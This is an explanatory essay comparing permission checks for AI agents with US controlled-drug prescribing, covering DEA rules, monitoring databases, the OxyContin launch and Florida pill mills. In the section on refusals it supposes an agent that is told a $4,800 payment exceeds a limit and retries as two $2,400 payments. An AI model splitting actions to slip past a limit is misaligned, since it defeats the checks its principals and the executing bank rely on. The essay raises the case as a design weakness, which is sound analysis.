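# Action-by-action permission for AI agents, modelled on controlled-drug prescribing

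## How one controlled prescription is authorised, and why AI agents raise the same question

AI agents are AI systems that take actions through software tools, such as sending a payment or changing a database, with little step-by-step direction. Under action-by-action permission, someone must authorise each consequential action before it happens, however well the agent has behaved until then. American medicine already works roughly like this for its most dangerous drugs. To prescribe oxycodone, a strong opioid painkiller, a doctor needs a federal registration. The doctor must also write an order for the particular patient, and a pharmacist with a separate legal duty must agree to fill it.

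Such drugs are legally called controlled substances. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 governs them under a single framework, which replaced nearly all earlier federal drug-control statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (2025), lawmakers had two competing aims. They wanted patients to get useful medicines, and they wanted to prevent diversion, the movement of those medicines into illegal sale or use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the Justice Department agency that runs the system, put the share of prescriptions covered by the Act at 10 to 11% in 2010.

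The central idea is a "closed system" of distribution. With few exceptions, everyone who makes, ships, prescribes or sells a controlled substance must register with DEA, and a registrant must be able to account for the drug at all times until it reaches a patient or is destroyed.

### Twenty tablets of oxycodone

Suppose a patient goes home after a knee operation with a prescription for twenty 5-milligram oxycodone tablets. Long before the operation, the government had put oxycodone on one of five lists, known as schedules, and nearly every later rule depends on which list it is. A lower number means tighter control. DEA's *Controlled Substance Schedules* gives examples for each:

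- Schedule I: heroin. It has no accepted medical use in the United States, so no doctor can prescribe it.
- Schedule II: oxycodone. It has a medical use, but also a high potential for abuse and for severe dependence.
- Schedule III: ketamine.
- Schedule IV: alprazolam, sold as Xanax.
- Schedule V: cough preparations with a small amount of codeine.

Congress can schedule a drug by passing a law. DEA can do it by regulation, but not entirely on its own authority: it must first get a scientific and medical evaluation, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes, and if FDA recommends against control, DEA may not schedule the drug. (In an emergency DEA can skip most of this and put a substance in Schedule I for up to two years, with a possible third.)

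DEA also caps how much oxycodone American factories may make. Each year it sets a total production quota for every Schedule I and II substance, then gives each manufacturer an individual quota. DEA's *Established Aggregate Production Quotas for Schedule I and II Controlled Substances* (2026) sets the quota for oxycodone meant for sale, rather than for conversion into other drugs, at 50,237,652 grams. This is about 50 tonnes, or on the order of ten billion tablets like the patient's. The figure is an initial one, and DEA published proposed adjustments to the 2026 quotas in late November. The total has to cover medical and research needs, exports and reserve stocks. For oxycodone and four other opioids, DEA must also estimate how much is diverted and reduce the quota accordingly.

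A quota limits the national total of a drug and doesn't determine whether a particular patient should have it. DEA points out that quotas don't restrict what doctors prescribe or what pharmacies order. The agency received 5,044 comments on the 2026 quotas, many from patients who said they had gone from pharmacy to pharmacy with valid prescriptions and who blamed the cuts. DEA replied that FDA listed no nationwide shortage of oxycodone products. Both accounts could be accurate, because a patient at the counter can't tell whether the obstacle is a quota, a nervous doctor or a distributor's limit on what the pharmacy can buy. Comments from people with a grievance don't settle which it was, but they do suggest that when several checks are stacked, a refusal at any one of them can leave a legitimate patient without medicine and without an explanation.

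The tablets go from the factory to a distributor and then to a retail pharmacy. For a Schedule II drug, the buyer at each step generally has to submit a written order, and DEA gets a copy. Registrants must keep records of every transaction and count their whole stock every two years, and many of the shipments are also recorded in ARCOS, a DEA tracking database.

Each of these businesses needs its own DEA registration, and so does the doctor. Manufacturers and distributors renew theirs every year, while pharmacies and doctors hold theirs for between one and three years. A registration covers only stated activities, and its holder can't transfer it without DEA's written consent. DEA grants a registration if it judges that doing so is consistent with the public interest, which depends largely on whether the applicant can guard against diversion and obey the law. The agency can also take a registration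 away, and it published decisions in cases about individual doctors, dentists, nurse practitioners or pharmacies in every month of the second half of 2026. The process for taking one away is deliberately slow, and unless there is an imminent danger to health or safety, the registrant gets notice, a chance of a hearing and an opportunity to submit a corrective plan.

The doctor may prescribe oxycodone, but whether to prescribe it to someone with a sore knee is a matter of medical judgement. That judgement is governed by section 1306.04(a) of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 1306.04(a)), which dates from 1971. Under the current text in the government's online edition, eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription must have "a legitimate medical purpose", and the practitioner must issue it in the usual course of professional practice. An order that a doctor writes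 outside professional treatment or authorised research is not a prescription under the Act, even if the signature is genuine and the form is complete.

After the doctor signs the order, an employee or human agent of the doctor may communicate it to the pharmacist, under wording already present in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011). The pharmacist then decides whether to fill it. Under section 1306.04(a), the doctor has the main responsibility for proper prescribing, but "a corresponding responsibility rests with the pharmacist", and anyone who knowingly fills a sham order faces penalties along with the person who wrote it. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) counts "at least 2 gatekeepers" in this arrangement. The pharmacist knows less than the doctor, not having examined the patient, but has some independence and a personal legal reason to refuse.

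Once the patient has the tablets, the pharmacy records the sale in the state's prescription drug monitoring program, a database in which later prescribers and pharmacists can look up what the patient has already received. The entry can prevent another sale only if someone reads it first. The record is also kept at the state level. DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), a December rule on remote prescribing, dropped a proposed nationwide check because it would have been impracticable. When the pharmacy reorders, its distributor must also look for suspicious orders, such as unusually large or frequent ones, and report them to DEA.

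The closed system ends when a pharmacy dispenses the drug to a patient. Patients don't register, and the DEA considers drugs in their possession to be outside the system. Only criminal law still applies, and under it even sharing a controlled drug with a friend can count as distribution.

### Permission for a person, a product and an act

Some of these checks are chokepoints, steps that an action must pass through and where someone can stop it. Others, like the database entry, only leave a record that someone can use later. For a comparison with software, it also helps to sort the checks by exactly what the government or the doctor is permitting.

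A DEA registration gives permission to a person or a firm. A different statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers products, and under it FDA must approve a drug before anyone may sell it. According to the Congressional Research Service, that law protects consumers from unsafe or ineffective products, while the Controlled Substances Act controls who gets hold of dangerous ones. FDA approval of an oxycodone tablet means that the tablet is a sound medicine, but not that it is right for a particular patient in a particular week. The prescription covers that decision. It is a kind of permit, meaning a record that authorises one specified action by a named party for a limited time.

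A government that has vetted a doctor and a drug has not approved everything the doctor does with that drug. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the defendant was a registered doctor who had handed out large amounts of methadone, another opioid, after inadequate examinations and with no precautions against misuse. The defence argued that Congress had created separate penalties for registrants, so a registered doctor could not face ordinary drug-trafficking charges. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a registered doctor who steps outside the usual course of professional practice can face the same charges as a street dealer.

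The Court later made such cases harder to prove. Under *Ruan v. United States* (2022), once a doctor produces evidence of being authorised to dispense, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorised or intended it to be. Carelessness is therefore not enough for a trafficking conviction, though a careless doctor can still lose their registration.

The system also makes exceptions to the one-order-per-patient pattern, including one for ambulance crews. *Registered EMS Agencies* (Houck, 2026) describes a DEA rule, in effect since March 2026, that makes emergency medical services agencies a new category of registrant. Their crews may give controlled drugs with no doctor present, under a "standing order" that a medical director has adopted in advance. One permission then covers many acts that nobody has yet specified, presumably because a patient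 in severe pain at the roadside can't wait for a signature. In exchange, the crew must record the drug, the date and the patient each time. So where delay is dangerous, regulators were willing to have the judgement made in advance and rely on records afterwards. Designers of permits for software would constantly be tempted to do the same, since speed is much of the reason for using an agent.

### A bank transfer by an AI agent

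Officials have begun to ask similar questions about permission for software agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous decision-making and taking action with limited human supervision". The draft outlines a possible project on applying existing identity standards to agents. Its questions for industry include how an agent could prove that it has authority for one specific action, and how to tie that action back to a human who authorised it. NIST has since published a summary of the replies and, according to *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of its cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), takes further comments on a rolling basis.

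Where a permit could go depends on what an agent's action consists of. A language model produces text and can't move money by itself. It acts through tools, which are functions that another program provides. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification of a widely used standard for connecting models to other software, sets out the steps. A server offers a list of tools, each with a name, the inputs it needs and usually a description. The model picks one, and the application in which the model runs sends the server a tool call, a short structured message with the tool's name and inputs. The server runs the tool and sends back the result. In the specification's example, a call to "get_weather" with the location "New York" returns 72°F and partly cloudy.

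A payment would look almost the same, but with an account number and an amount as the inputs. In an invented example, a small building firm uses an agent to handle its bills, and the agent is about to send $4,800 to a timber supplier. The firm is the principal, which means that the agent acts on its behalf and the firm answers for the agent. The bank is the executing party, which carries out the action but can refuse to, as a pharmacist can.

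| Permission for | The oxycodone tablets | The $4,800 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| A person or firm | DEA registration of the doctor, the pharmacy and their suppliers | The bank's record that this firm may let this agent start payments |
| A product | FDA approval of the drug | An assessment of this version of the agent's software as fit for payment work |
| An act | A prescription for one patient | A permit for one payment of $4,800 to one account, against one invoice, valid until Friday |

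Suppose the invoice is a forgery, identical to the supplier's usual one except for the account number. The firm is a customer in good standing and the software has passed its assessment, but neither check stops the money from going to a thief. Only the permit might prevent this, depending on how it was issued. If a person at the firm took the account number from the supplier's existing records, the bank will notice that the transfer doesn't match the permit. If the person clicked "approve" on whatever the agent put on the screen, the permit also names the thief's account, so the bank finds no mismatch.

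If a bank had a duty like the pharmacist's corresponding responsibility, it would have to do more than match a payment to a permit. It would have to refuse a permit that was in order but looked wrong, for example because a firm that had paid a supplier at the same account for years suddenly used a different account. This extrapolates from drug law, and it is probably the hardest part of the pharmacy model to copy, because comparing two records is easy to automate, while a duty to be suspicious is at least much harder to write down.

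Permissions in the Model Context Protocol look more like registrations than prescriptions. Booth and colleagues note that it mainly authorises agents through OAuth, a standard in which a program presents a token to prove what access it has. A server can use the token to decide which tools to show the caller. The token determines what kinds of action an agent may take, so the $4,800 transfer would go unexamined if the token covered payments in general. For individual actions, the protocol recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call and that the application show them the inputs first. The specification uses "should" for both, so a developer can leave them out. Under its security section, servers "must" check their inputs, control access and limit the rate of calls, but none of these rules concerns the purpose of a call.

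Perhaps the best argument for going further comes from one of NIST's questions. Security engineers try to give each program "least privilege", the minimum access it needs. Booth and colleagues ask how to do that for an agent when nobody can fully predict at the start what it will have to do. DEA has the same kind of problem with doctors, because when it registers a doctor it can't know who the patients will be. Under the prescription system, the decision about each patient waits until that patient arrives. Booth and colleagues don't mention prescriptions, so the parallel is an inference.

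### Where the comparison strains

There are also reasons to doubt that the drug system's checks would carry over to agents. The closed system tracks physical tablets, which sit in one vault at a time, where an inspector can count them. Most of what an agent does leaves no stock to count. Bank transfers are a favourable case, because the bank controls the ledger and nobody can spend the money without going through the bank. But when an agent runs code on its principal's own computer, there may be no executing party to act as the pharmacist.

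Refusal may also work differently for agents. A patient turned away by a pharmacist has to make another trip to try again. Under the protocol, a tool that rejects a request, for example because a value is out of range, returns an error message, and the specification recommends passing that message to the model so that it can correct itself and retry. This is sensible for a mistyped date, but with a payment limit, an agent that learns $4,800 is too much might try two payments of $2,400 without meaning to evade the limit. Whether the bank catches this depends on whether it checks the calls separately or together. Monitoring databases exist so that a patient's prescriptions can be checked together.

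Deterrence is also harder to apply to AI agents. 21 CFR 1306.04(a) is effective largely because doctors and pharmacists can lose their livelihoods or go to prison, and after *Ruan* criminal liability depends on what they knew. Courts attribute knowledge to companies through their employees, but a program isn't an employee and has no licence to lose. Any penalty would have to fall on the principal, the developer or the executing party, and each could plausibly say it did not know what the agent was about to do. The slow, careful process for revoking a registration also seems less adequate when the registrant could make thousands of transfers between the notice and the hearing.

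People have been trying to get round the drug system for more than fifty years, some with forged paper and some with valid registrations, and that history is needed to judge its checks because diagrams of the two systems can't settle the matter. The useful questions about each check are whether it stopped harm, how people evaded it, and whether it would still work if software were asking for permission. The history provides only indirect evidence on the last question. A check that worked because doctors feared prison may have no effect on a program, while one that failed because a pharmacist was too busy to look anything up might work better if a computer did the lookup.

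## Triplicate forms and monitoring databases

When the drug company Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin in January 1996, doctors in Texas had to prescribe it on a state-issued form in three copies, as they did any Schedule II drug. The doctor kept one copy and gave the patient the other two for the pharmacist, who filed one and sent the other to a state agency. The agency kept a database of the forms and searched it for irregular prescribing. California, Idaho, Illinois and New York had the same rule, in California's case since 1939.

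OxyContin was a slow-release version of oxycodone. A tablet held enough of the drug for twelve hours, and anyone who crushed it could get the whole dose at once. Purdue's revenue from OxyContin rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000. Because Purdue launched the drug nationwide, it is hard to separate its effect on overdose deaths from other changes at the time, such as new guidelines that encouraged doctors to treat pain more aggressively. *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts* (Alpert, Evans and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to use the five states with triplicate forms to address this problem.

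Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the death rate in the states with the forms from the change in the states without them. This removes permanent differences between the states and trends that affected the whole country. The result is the effect of greater exposure to OxyContin, provided that death rates in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, as they roughly had between 1983 and 1995.

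By 2000, the states without triplicate forms were receiving more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person as the states with them. Hydrocodone, a similar painkiller, was mostly in Schedule III at the time, so the forms didn't cover it, and the two groups of states received almost identical amounts.

Before 1996 the triplicate states had the higher overdose death rates. Within a few years the order had reversed, and the gap kept growing.

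| Period | Extra overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people in states without the forms | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

Alpert and colleagues estimate that the other states would have had 34% fewer overdose deaths between 1996 and 2017 if they had required triplicate forms when OxyContin launched. The last row includes many deaths from heroin and fentanyl, which some OxyContin users switched to after 2010.

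### How a paper form changed a sales plan

All five states had given up their forms by 2004, so the forms could no longer deter anyone, yet the gap kept widening for more than a decade. Alpert and colleagues favour an explanation based on Purdue's internal documents, which they obtained through public-records requests in three states.

In 1995 Purdue paid for focus groups with doctors. Those in triplicate states disliked the forms because the paperwork was a nuisance and the idea of the government questioning their judgement caused "a high level of anxiety". The researchers concluded that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Doctors also had to buy the forms and store their copies for years, and many didn't bother. In 2001 only 57.6% of California's doctors requested any, so the rest could not prescribe Schedule II opioids at all.

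Purdue then told its sales force to concentrate on the doctors who already prescribed the most. States that got little marketing at first had few heavy prescribers, so they continued to get little. Federal data on payments to doctors, such as meals and travel, still showed this pattern in 2013–2016. States without a triplicate program at the launch received 44 to 71% more OxyContin payments per person than states with one. Purdue also seems to have tried to influence the triplicate rules, since its 1999 budget set aside $750,000 for a program to "impact the regulatory environment for opioid prescribing in triplicate states".

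Lasting caution among doctors who had spent years filling in the forms does not seem enough to explain why triplicate states stayed relatively safe. Indiana and Michigan dropped their triplicate programs in 1994, two years before OxyContin's launch. Their doctors still prescribed little oxycodone in 1995, but the two states' overdose deaths went on to follow nearly the same path as in states that had never had the forms.

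This is good evidence for marketing, though two states are a small sample, and Alpert and colleagues have no state-by-state figures for what Purdue spent at the launch. The larger claim, that OxyContin explains much of the national rise in deaths, is more contested. A published critique, *Origins of the Opioid Crisis Reexamined*, calls the evidence "largely uninformative" about the drug's role and treats OxyContin as one part of a general rise in prescription opioids between 1991 and 2012. The hydrocodone figures count somewhat against that reading, since states that were simply wary of opioids should have received less hydrocodone too. But with only five triplicate states, four of them among the largest in the country, some doubt is reasonable. (Alpert and colleagues did compare those four with the four largest other states, and the gap in deaths was bigger.)

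A narrower finding is fairly secure and matters more for permits in general. The forms place a burden on the doctor, who starts the transaction, but much of their effect seems to have come from a company that never had to fill them in.

### What replaced the forms

States have collected prescription records on and off since 1918, when New York started the first monitoring program. It ran until 1921 and covered opium, cocaine and morphine, among other drugs. Modern programs are electronic, and the federal government has helped pay for them with competitive grants since 2002. By 2021, every state and the District of Columbia had a working prescription drug monitoring program.

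The early electronic databases spared doctors the trouble of the paper forms, because pharmacies sent in the data and doctors had to do nothing. Kentucky's system, KASPER, dates from 1999. Pharmacies there at first had seven days to report a sale, and since 2012 they have had one. Even with a one-day deadline, a patient who fills a prescription for twenty oxycodone tablets in the morning could see a second doctor that afternoon, and the second doctor's search might not show the morning's sale.

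States had different rules about who could look at the records. Law-enforcement agencies had developed the early programs, and some states barred doctors from the data or let them look up only their current patients. In some states the program warned doctors and pharmacies when a patient's purchases looked suspicious, but in others such warnings were illegal. Kentucky allows doctors to assign staff to search for them.

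The rules on who must search the database vary just as much. Under Kentucky's 2012 law, a doctor must register and search the database before prescribing any Schedule II drug, or a Schedule III drug that contains hydrocodone. The law exempts medical emergencies and drugs given around the time of surgery, but unlike the laws of many other states, it does not exempt small prescriptions. Nevada, Delaware and Ohio chose a much weaker rule, requiring a search only when the doctor already had reason to suspect the patient. Louisiana's requirement applied only to pain clinics.

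Each database also stops at the state line unless the states have agreed to share. Kentucky began sharing with Ohio in 2011.

### Doctor shopping

These databases are mainly aimed at doctor shopping, which means obtaining overlapping prescriptions from several prescribers who do not know of one another. Each prescription can look proper to the doctor who signs it, so no check on a single order will find the problem.

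McDonald and Carlson's *Estimating the Prevalence of Opioid Diversion by "Doctor Shoppers" in the United States* (2013) gives the best-known national estimate. It used records of 146 million opioid prescriptions from 2008, covering about three-quarters of American retail pharmacies. Patients' names were encrypted, but each patient's purchases were linked. Most earlier researchers had picked a cut-off, such as five doctors in a year, and counted everyone above it. McDonald and Carlson instead asked how many distinct groups of buyers would produce the pattern in the data. If all patients had belonged to a single group, about 19,000 would have used more than five prescribers in ten months, but 359,000 did. Three groups fitted the data well, and the presumed doctor shoppers were the smallest.

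That group made up 0.7% of opioid buyers but bought 1.9% of all opioid prescriptions and 4% of the total amount, adjusted for strength. On average, its members obtained 32 prescriptions from ten prescribers in the year. McDonald and Carlson did not have the patients' diagnoses, and they cautioned that few of these patients could be classed with certainty as diverting drugs. Some probably had real pain and badly coordinated care.

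If the 4% is about right, a database that identified every doctor shopper would still not affect most of the opioid supply. It also wouldn't record what happens to the drugs after the sale. *Prescription drug monitoring and drug overdose mortality* (Li, Brady and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2009 national survey in which 65% of people who misused prescription drugs had got them from friends or relatives, and 20% from a doctor.

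Deciding where to put the check is also difficult. Schneberk, Raffetto and colleagues (2020), in *Opioid prescription patterns among patients who doctor shop*, studied a sample of three million patients in California's database between 2008 and 2015. Of these, 1.3% had at some point used six or more prescribers within six months. These patients got a little over half of their opioids, by strength, from one main prescriber. Emergency doctors and others who saw them only occasionally supplied 2 to 5%, although nearly all the patients had received at least one prescription from such a doctor. So even a correct refusal in an emergency department may change very little about how much the patient takes.

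### Optional and mandatory checks

For years most states let doctors choose whether to check the prescription monitoring database, and most doctors didn't check it. A year after Florida opened its database, fewer than one doctor in ten had created a login. Officials in Rhode Island estimated that doctors consulted the state's database for 10% of prescriptions. When New York made the search compulsory in 2013, the number of registered users grew fourteenfold, and daily searches rose from fewer than 400 to more than 40,000.

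Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, measured how prescription databases affected patients' behaviour. They used claims from 2007 to 2013 from Medicare's drug program, which covers elderly and disabled people. Over that period, seventeen states started a database without requiring anyone to consult it, and ten states introduced some kind of mandatory check. The optional databases had no effect on any of their measures of misuse. Mandatory checks reduced the share of patients with five or more prescribers by 8%, and the share who used five or more pharmacies by over 15%. As a test, they also looked at antidepressants and statins (cholesterol drugs), which patients have little reason to seek from several prescribers or pharmacies, and found no change.

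The broadest mandates, which required doctors to check the database even when they suspected nothing, reduced excessive quantities the most. Ukert and Polsky (2023) similarly found that only the broadest mandates reduced opioid prescribing to working-age patients leaving emergency departments. This makes sense because doctor shoppers rely on not arousing suspicion, so a rule that requires a check only when the doctor is suspicious will tend to miss them.

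After a state required prescribers to check its monitoring database, its residents got more of their opioids from prescribers in other states. The increase was about a third of a standard deviation on Buchmueller and Carey's measure. This small-scale displacement happened because the states' databases were hardly connected to one another.

### Information or trouble

A mandatory search gives the doctor the patient's history, as intended, but it also takes time. Either effect could reduce prescribing, and statewide totals can't show which did. *Hassle Costs versus Information* (Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson, 2022) separates the two using Kentucky's 2012 mandate.

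The study used data from a large private insurer to compare emergency department visits in Kentucky with those in 34 states that had no mandate. Emergency patients can't choose their doctor, and the doctor usually knows nothing about them. The study focused on patients who had filled no opioid prescription in the previous six months. A database search for these patients comes back blank, which gives the doctor no reason to refuse. If they also received fewer opioids after the mandate, something other than information must have been responsible.

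In a simple model, a doctor prescribes when the expected benefit to the patient, *v*, is at least as large as the burden of writing the prescription, *c*. The mandate raises that burden to *c′*. Patients whose *v* falls between *c* and *c′* no longer get the drug, and the doctor doesn't run the search for them because it isn't worth the time. Their share is A. For patients above *c′*, the doctor does search, and if the record shows recent opioids, the doctor may lower the estimate of *v* and decide against prescribing. The share who lose the drug this way is B. Prescribing therefore falls by A among patients with a blank record and by A + B among patients with a history. The difference, B, is the effect of information.

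After the mandate, the share of all emergency patients who got an opioid fell by 2.3 percentage points, from about 26%. It fell by 1.5 points for patients with no recent opioid history and by 3.5 points for those with one. The estimated difference between the groups is 1.9 points rather than 2.0 because of rounding. Patients with a history made up 38% of visits, so the information in the database accounts for 0.38 × 1.9, or about 0.7 of the 2.3 points, which is 31% of the fall. The other 69% came from the trouble of checking the database, which economists call a hassle cost.

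Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson also give a second calculation, weighted by diagnosis, in which the split is about even. But more than half of its information share comes from fractures and kidney stones, which were only 6% of visits. For those visits, the calculation divides by an overall fall too small to distinguish from zero. The first figure seems more reliable, though neither is precise. In one of the stricter statistical tests, Kentucky's overall fall was not clearly distinguishable from the changes in the comparison states.

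Information did reduce prescribing where it was meant to, by nearly 9 percentage points, or 20%, among patients who had recently used three or more prescribers or pharmacies.

More surprisingly, the trouble of running a search mostly reduced prescribing where opioids usually aren't needed. For fractures and kidney stones, which usually do call for an opioid, patients with no recent history were as likely to get one as before. For back pain, headaches and sprains, which usually don't, prescribing fell by 6 points across all patients. Doctors apparently ran the search when they thought the patient needed the drug and otherwise offered something else, or nothing. *How Well Do Doctors Know Their Patients?*, by Buchmueller, Carey and Meille, compared Kentucky with Indiana and found that some doctors who had rarely prescribed opioids stopped altogether, which it attributes to the effort of registering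 for and using the system.

Making the database more convenient could therefore make it less effective. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson estimate that removing all the trouble of using it would raise prescribing for the unsuitable conditions by at least 2.8 points. They mention one piece of contrary evidence, a 2021 paper that found fewer opioid deaths in states that built the database into doctors' own record systems. The trouble also takes up something like 13.5 hours of a family doctor's time a year. They could not measure pain, so some of the patients who went without opioids may have suffered as a result.

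The 69% includes every effect other than information, which is an important caveat for the comparison with software. Some of it could be unease about being watched, which Purdue's focus groups had found among doctors in triplicate states. Alpert, Dykstra and Jacobson think this part is small, because Kentucky had been collecting the records for more than a decade before the mandate and doctors already knew it. That is plausible, but they can't separate this unease from the rest of the 69%.

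### The dispute over deaths

It would be natural to expect fewer overdose deaths from all this, and here the evidence is contradictory.

The earliest results were discouraging. Li and colleagues compared states with and without a working database between 1999 and 2008 and found that having one was associated with 11% more overdose deaths. The estimates for individual states ranged from a 35% decrease in Michigan to a more than threefold increase in Nevada. Few doctors opened the databases, so they can hardly have tripled deaths, and the comparison probably reflected other differences between the states. Li and colleagues suggest that they had not fully allowed for regional differences, such as the severity of the epidemic in Appalachia. They also suggest that police use of the data may have pushed drug users into riskier habits.

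Studies of mandatory checks don't agree either. Buchmueller and Carey found a fall in opioid poisonings among Medicare patients that was too small to distinguish from chance. *Systematic Evaluation of State Policy Interventions Targeting the US Opioid Epidemic, 2007-2018* (Lee, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) examined six kinds of state policy together, comparing each state that adopted a policy with states that had shown similar trends beforehand. After mandatory checks began, deaths from the class of opioids that includes oxycodone fell by about 520 per 300 million people, and deaths from methadone fell by about 120. Several of the other policies were associated with more deaths from illicit drugs. Lee and colleagues suggest that the restrictions did reduce prescriptions, and that this pushed dependent users towards more dangerous drugs.

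That may well be true, but their method also linked laws that widened access to naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, to about 1,340 more deaths per 300 million people, nearly all involving synthetic opioids such as fentanyl. It seems more likely that states passed these laws as fentanyl arrived than that the laws killed people on this scale. If matching didn't remove that kind of bias for naloxone laws, it may not have removed it for monitoring databases.

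The most recent work on deaths is the least favourable. Joshi, Jent and colleagues (2025), in *Racial and Ethnic Differences in the Effects of Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Laws*, followed 1,340 counties from 2013 to 2020. Mandatory checks were associated with 11% more overdose deaths overall, and 24% more among Hispanic people. Deaths from the oxycodone class alone showed no clear change overall, but rose by 11% among Black people and 14% among Hispanic people. These last two increases are hard to explain by a move to street drugs alone, but they are only just distinguishable from chance.

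Dave, Erten and colleagues (2025), in *Fighting abuse with prescription tracking*, read the literature more favourably. In their summary, optional databases did little, while mandatory ones reduced misuse and deaths from prescription opioids, though a rise in heroin deaths may have offset some of the gain. In their own study of partner violence, police reports from female victims fell by about 9% after a mandate, although incidents in which the offender was a suspected heroin user rose slightly.

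Some of this disagreement is only apparent. If patients turn to a street supply, a mandate can reduce deaths from prescribed oxycodone but increase total deaths in the same year, so the result depends on which deaths a researcher counts. It also depends on the years studied. Buchmueller and Carey's data end in 2013, when prescription opioids still dominated, while Joshi and colleagues' data start that year and run through the spread of fentanyl.

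Researchers also differ on what counts as a mandate. Buchmueller and Carey count ten states with one by the end of 2013, including Louisiana, which had a rule for pain clinics. Joshi and colleagues exclude laws limited to particular settings and count two states in 2013 and 36 by 2020. Dave and colleagues count 19 in 2019. New laws passed within a year are unlikely to explain the 17-state gap between the last two counts, so some states that one team treats as having a mandate are probably comparison states for another.

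Timing within each state is a further problem. According to Dave and colleagues, use of the databases in the early mandate states took at least three or four years to peak, and the fall in partner violence appeared only after about four years. Joshi and colleagues allow for a one-year delay.

The evidence that mandatory checks reduce prescribing and doctor shopping is much stronger than the evidence that they raise or lower deaths. This is a problem for someone designing a permit, because a check can work as intended where it applies and the harm it was meant to prevent may still increase, depending on what else people can get.

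### Lookups by software

If a rule required an AI agent to search a shared record before each payment, the search would take perhaps a fraction of a second and wouldn't keep patients waiting, as it does when an emergency doctor has to search. In terms of the Kentucky model, *c′* is almost equal to *c*, and A is close to zero. This is an inference, because none of the research on monitoring databases deals with software, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong. The trouble of searching deters a busy doctor but wouldn't deter a program, and presumably neither would unease about being watched. Only the information effect can be expected to carry over to the agent itself, and it was the smaller part of the total effect in Kentucky.

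A designer could try to restore the inconvenience by adding a fee or a deliberate delay to each lookup. The agent would respond only if its developer had built it to take these into account, but the people around it would respond either way. A firm that finds permits tedious may use its agent for fewer things, and a vendor may prefer to sell where permits aren't required, much as Purdue did. Using the agent less could be useful or harmful, depending on which uses the firm drops. Kentucky's doctors mostly dropped the prescriptions that mattered least, but they were using medical judgement about one patient at a time, whereas a firm that switches off a whole feature doesn't judge each use separately.

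Checking records before approving an action could work better with software than it did with doctors. The optional databases failed largely because hardly anyone used them, whereas a bank can refuse any payment that arrives without a completed search. But a search helps only if there is a history to find. In Kentucky, 62% of emergency visits before the mandate were by patients with no recent opioid record, so searching the database would have added nothing. A patient who wants a blank record has to stay off opioids for months or obtain a false identity, but an agent might need only a new account. Unless the record follows the agent's principal, searches will keep coming back blank for the agents whose past misuse they are meant to reveal.

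## Florida's pain clinics

Florida had no working monitoring database until 2011, and it let doctors sell controlled drugs from their own offices. In 2010, 98 of the 100 American doctors who dispensed the most oxycodone from their offices worked in Florida, according to *Decline in Drug Overdose Deaths After State Policy Changes* (Johnson, Paulozzi and colleagues, 2014). By then the state was notorious for pill mills, clinics that sell controlled prescriptions or drugs with little or no real medical care. Their doctors held valid licences, and their signed orders looked like any others.

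### American Pain

Christopher George owned American Pain, a clinic in Boca Raton. *These Florida brothers ran one of the largest opioid 'pill mills'* (Karimi) describes a clinic where customers could get both prescriptions and pills, and where a bouncer warned them not to snort their tablets in the parking lot. *United States of America versus Joseph Castronuovo, M.D., Cynthia Cadet, M.D.* (Robreno, 2016), written for a federal appeals court, gives more detail in its summary of the trial of two of George's doctors.

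Cynthia Cadet answered a Craigslist advertisement. George told her at the interview that the clinic's only business was prescribing drugs to people who "allege to be in pain". He offered her $75 per patient, plus $1,000 a week for the use of her dispensing licence. Joseph Castronuovo worked part-time at George's other clinic, Executive Pain, for the same $75 per patient and up to $200 a day for his licence, so he could earn $3,200 on a day with 40 patients. Before collecting their pay, the doctors signed a form stating that they had not seen or done anything illegal at the office.

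Cadet saw as many as 100 patients a day. Security video and patient records for one day show that she spent an average of 4 minutes and 40 seconds with each patient. She prescribed 21,650 oxycodone tablets that day, most of them 30 milligrams, and 3,600 Xanax tablets. The oxycodone tablets contained as much of the drug as about 5,600 prescriptions for twenty 5-milligram tablets. The clinic paid her about $1.2 million in all.

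George and his twin brother Jeffrey ran four clinics between them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Thirty-Two Indicted in Broward and Palm Beach Counties* (2011) put their combined sales at about 20 million oxycodone pills between 2008 and early 2010. According to the indictment, American Pain alone saw nearly 500 patients a day by 2010, and about 80% of its prescriptions were for people who gave out-of-state addresses. These were allegations, but the department's *Three More Defendants Sentenced in Broward and Palm Beach Counties* (2012) reports that 28 of the 32 defendants, including both brothers, had pleaded guilty. Jeffrey George received fifteen and a half years in prison. Christopher received more than seventeen, which a judge later cut to fourteen, according to New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Christopher George, Pill Mill King, Has Sentence Reduced*.

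The clinics got past most of the checks that normally apply to an oxycodone prescription. Their doctors had the authority to prescribe, and the clinics dispensed the pills themselves, so no outside pharmacist saw the order. Florida had no prescription database, and a doctor in Kentucky or Tennessee who searched the home state's records would not have found a purchase made in Florida. Many pill mills took only cash or cards, so no insurer had a record of the visit. Drug suppliers asked American Pain about its patients, but Cadet signed forms that understated how many there were and how many came from other states.

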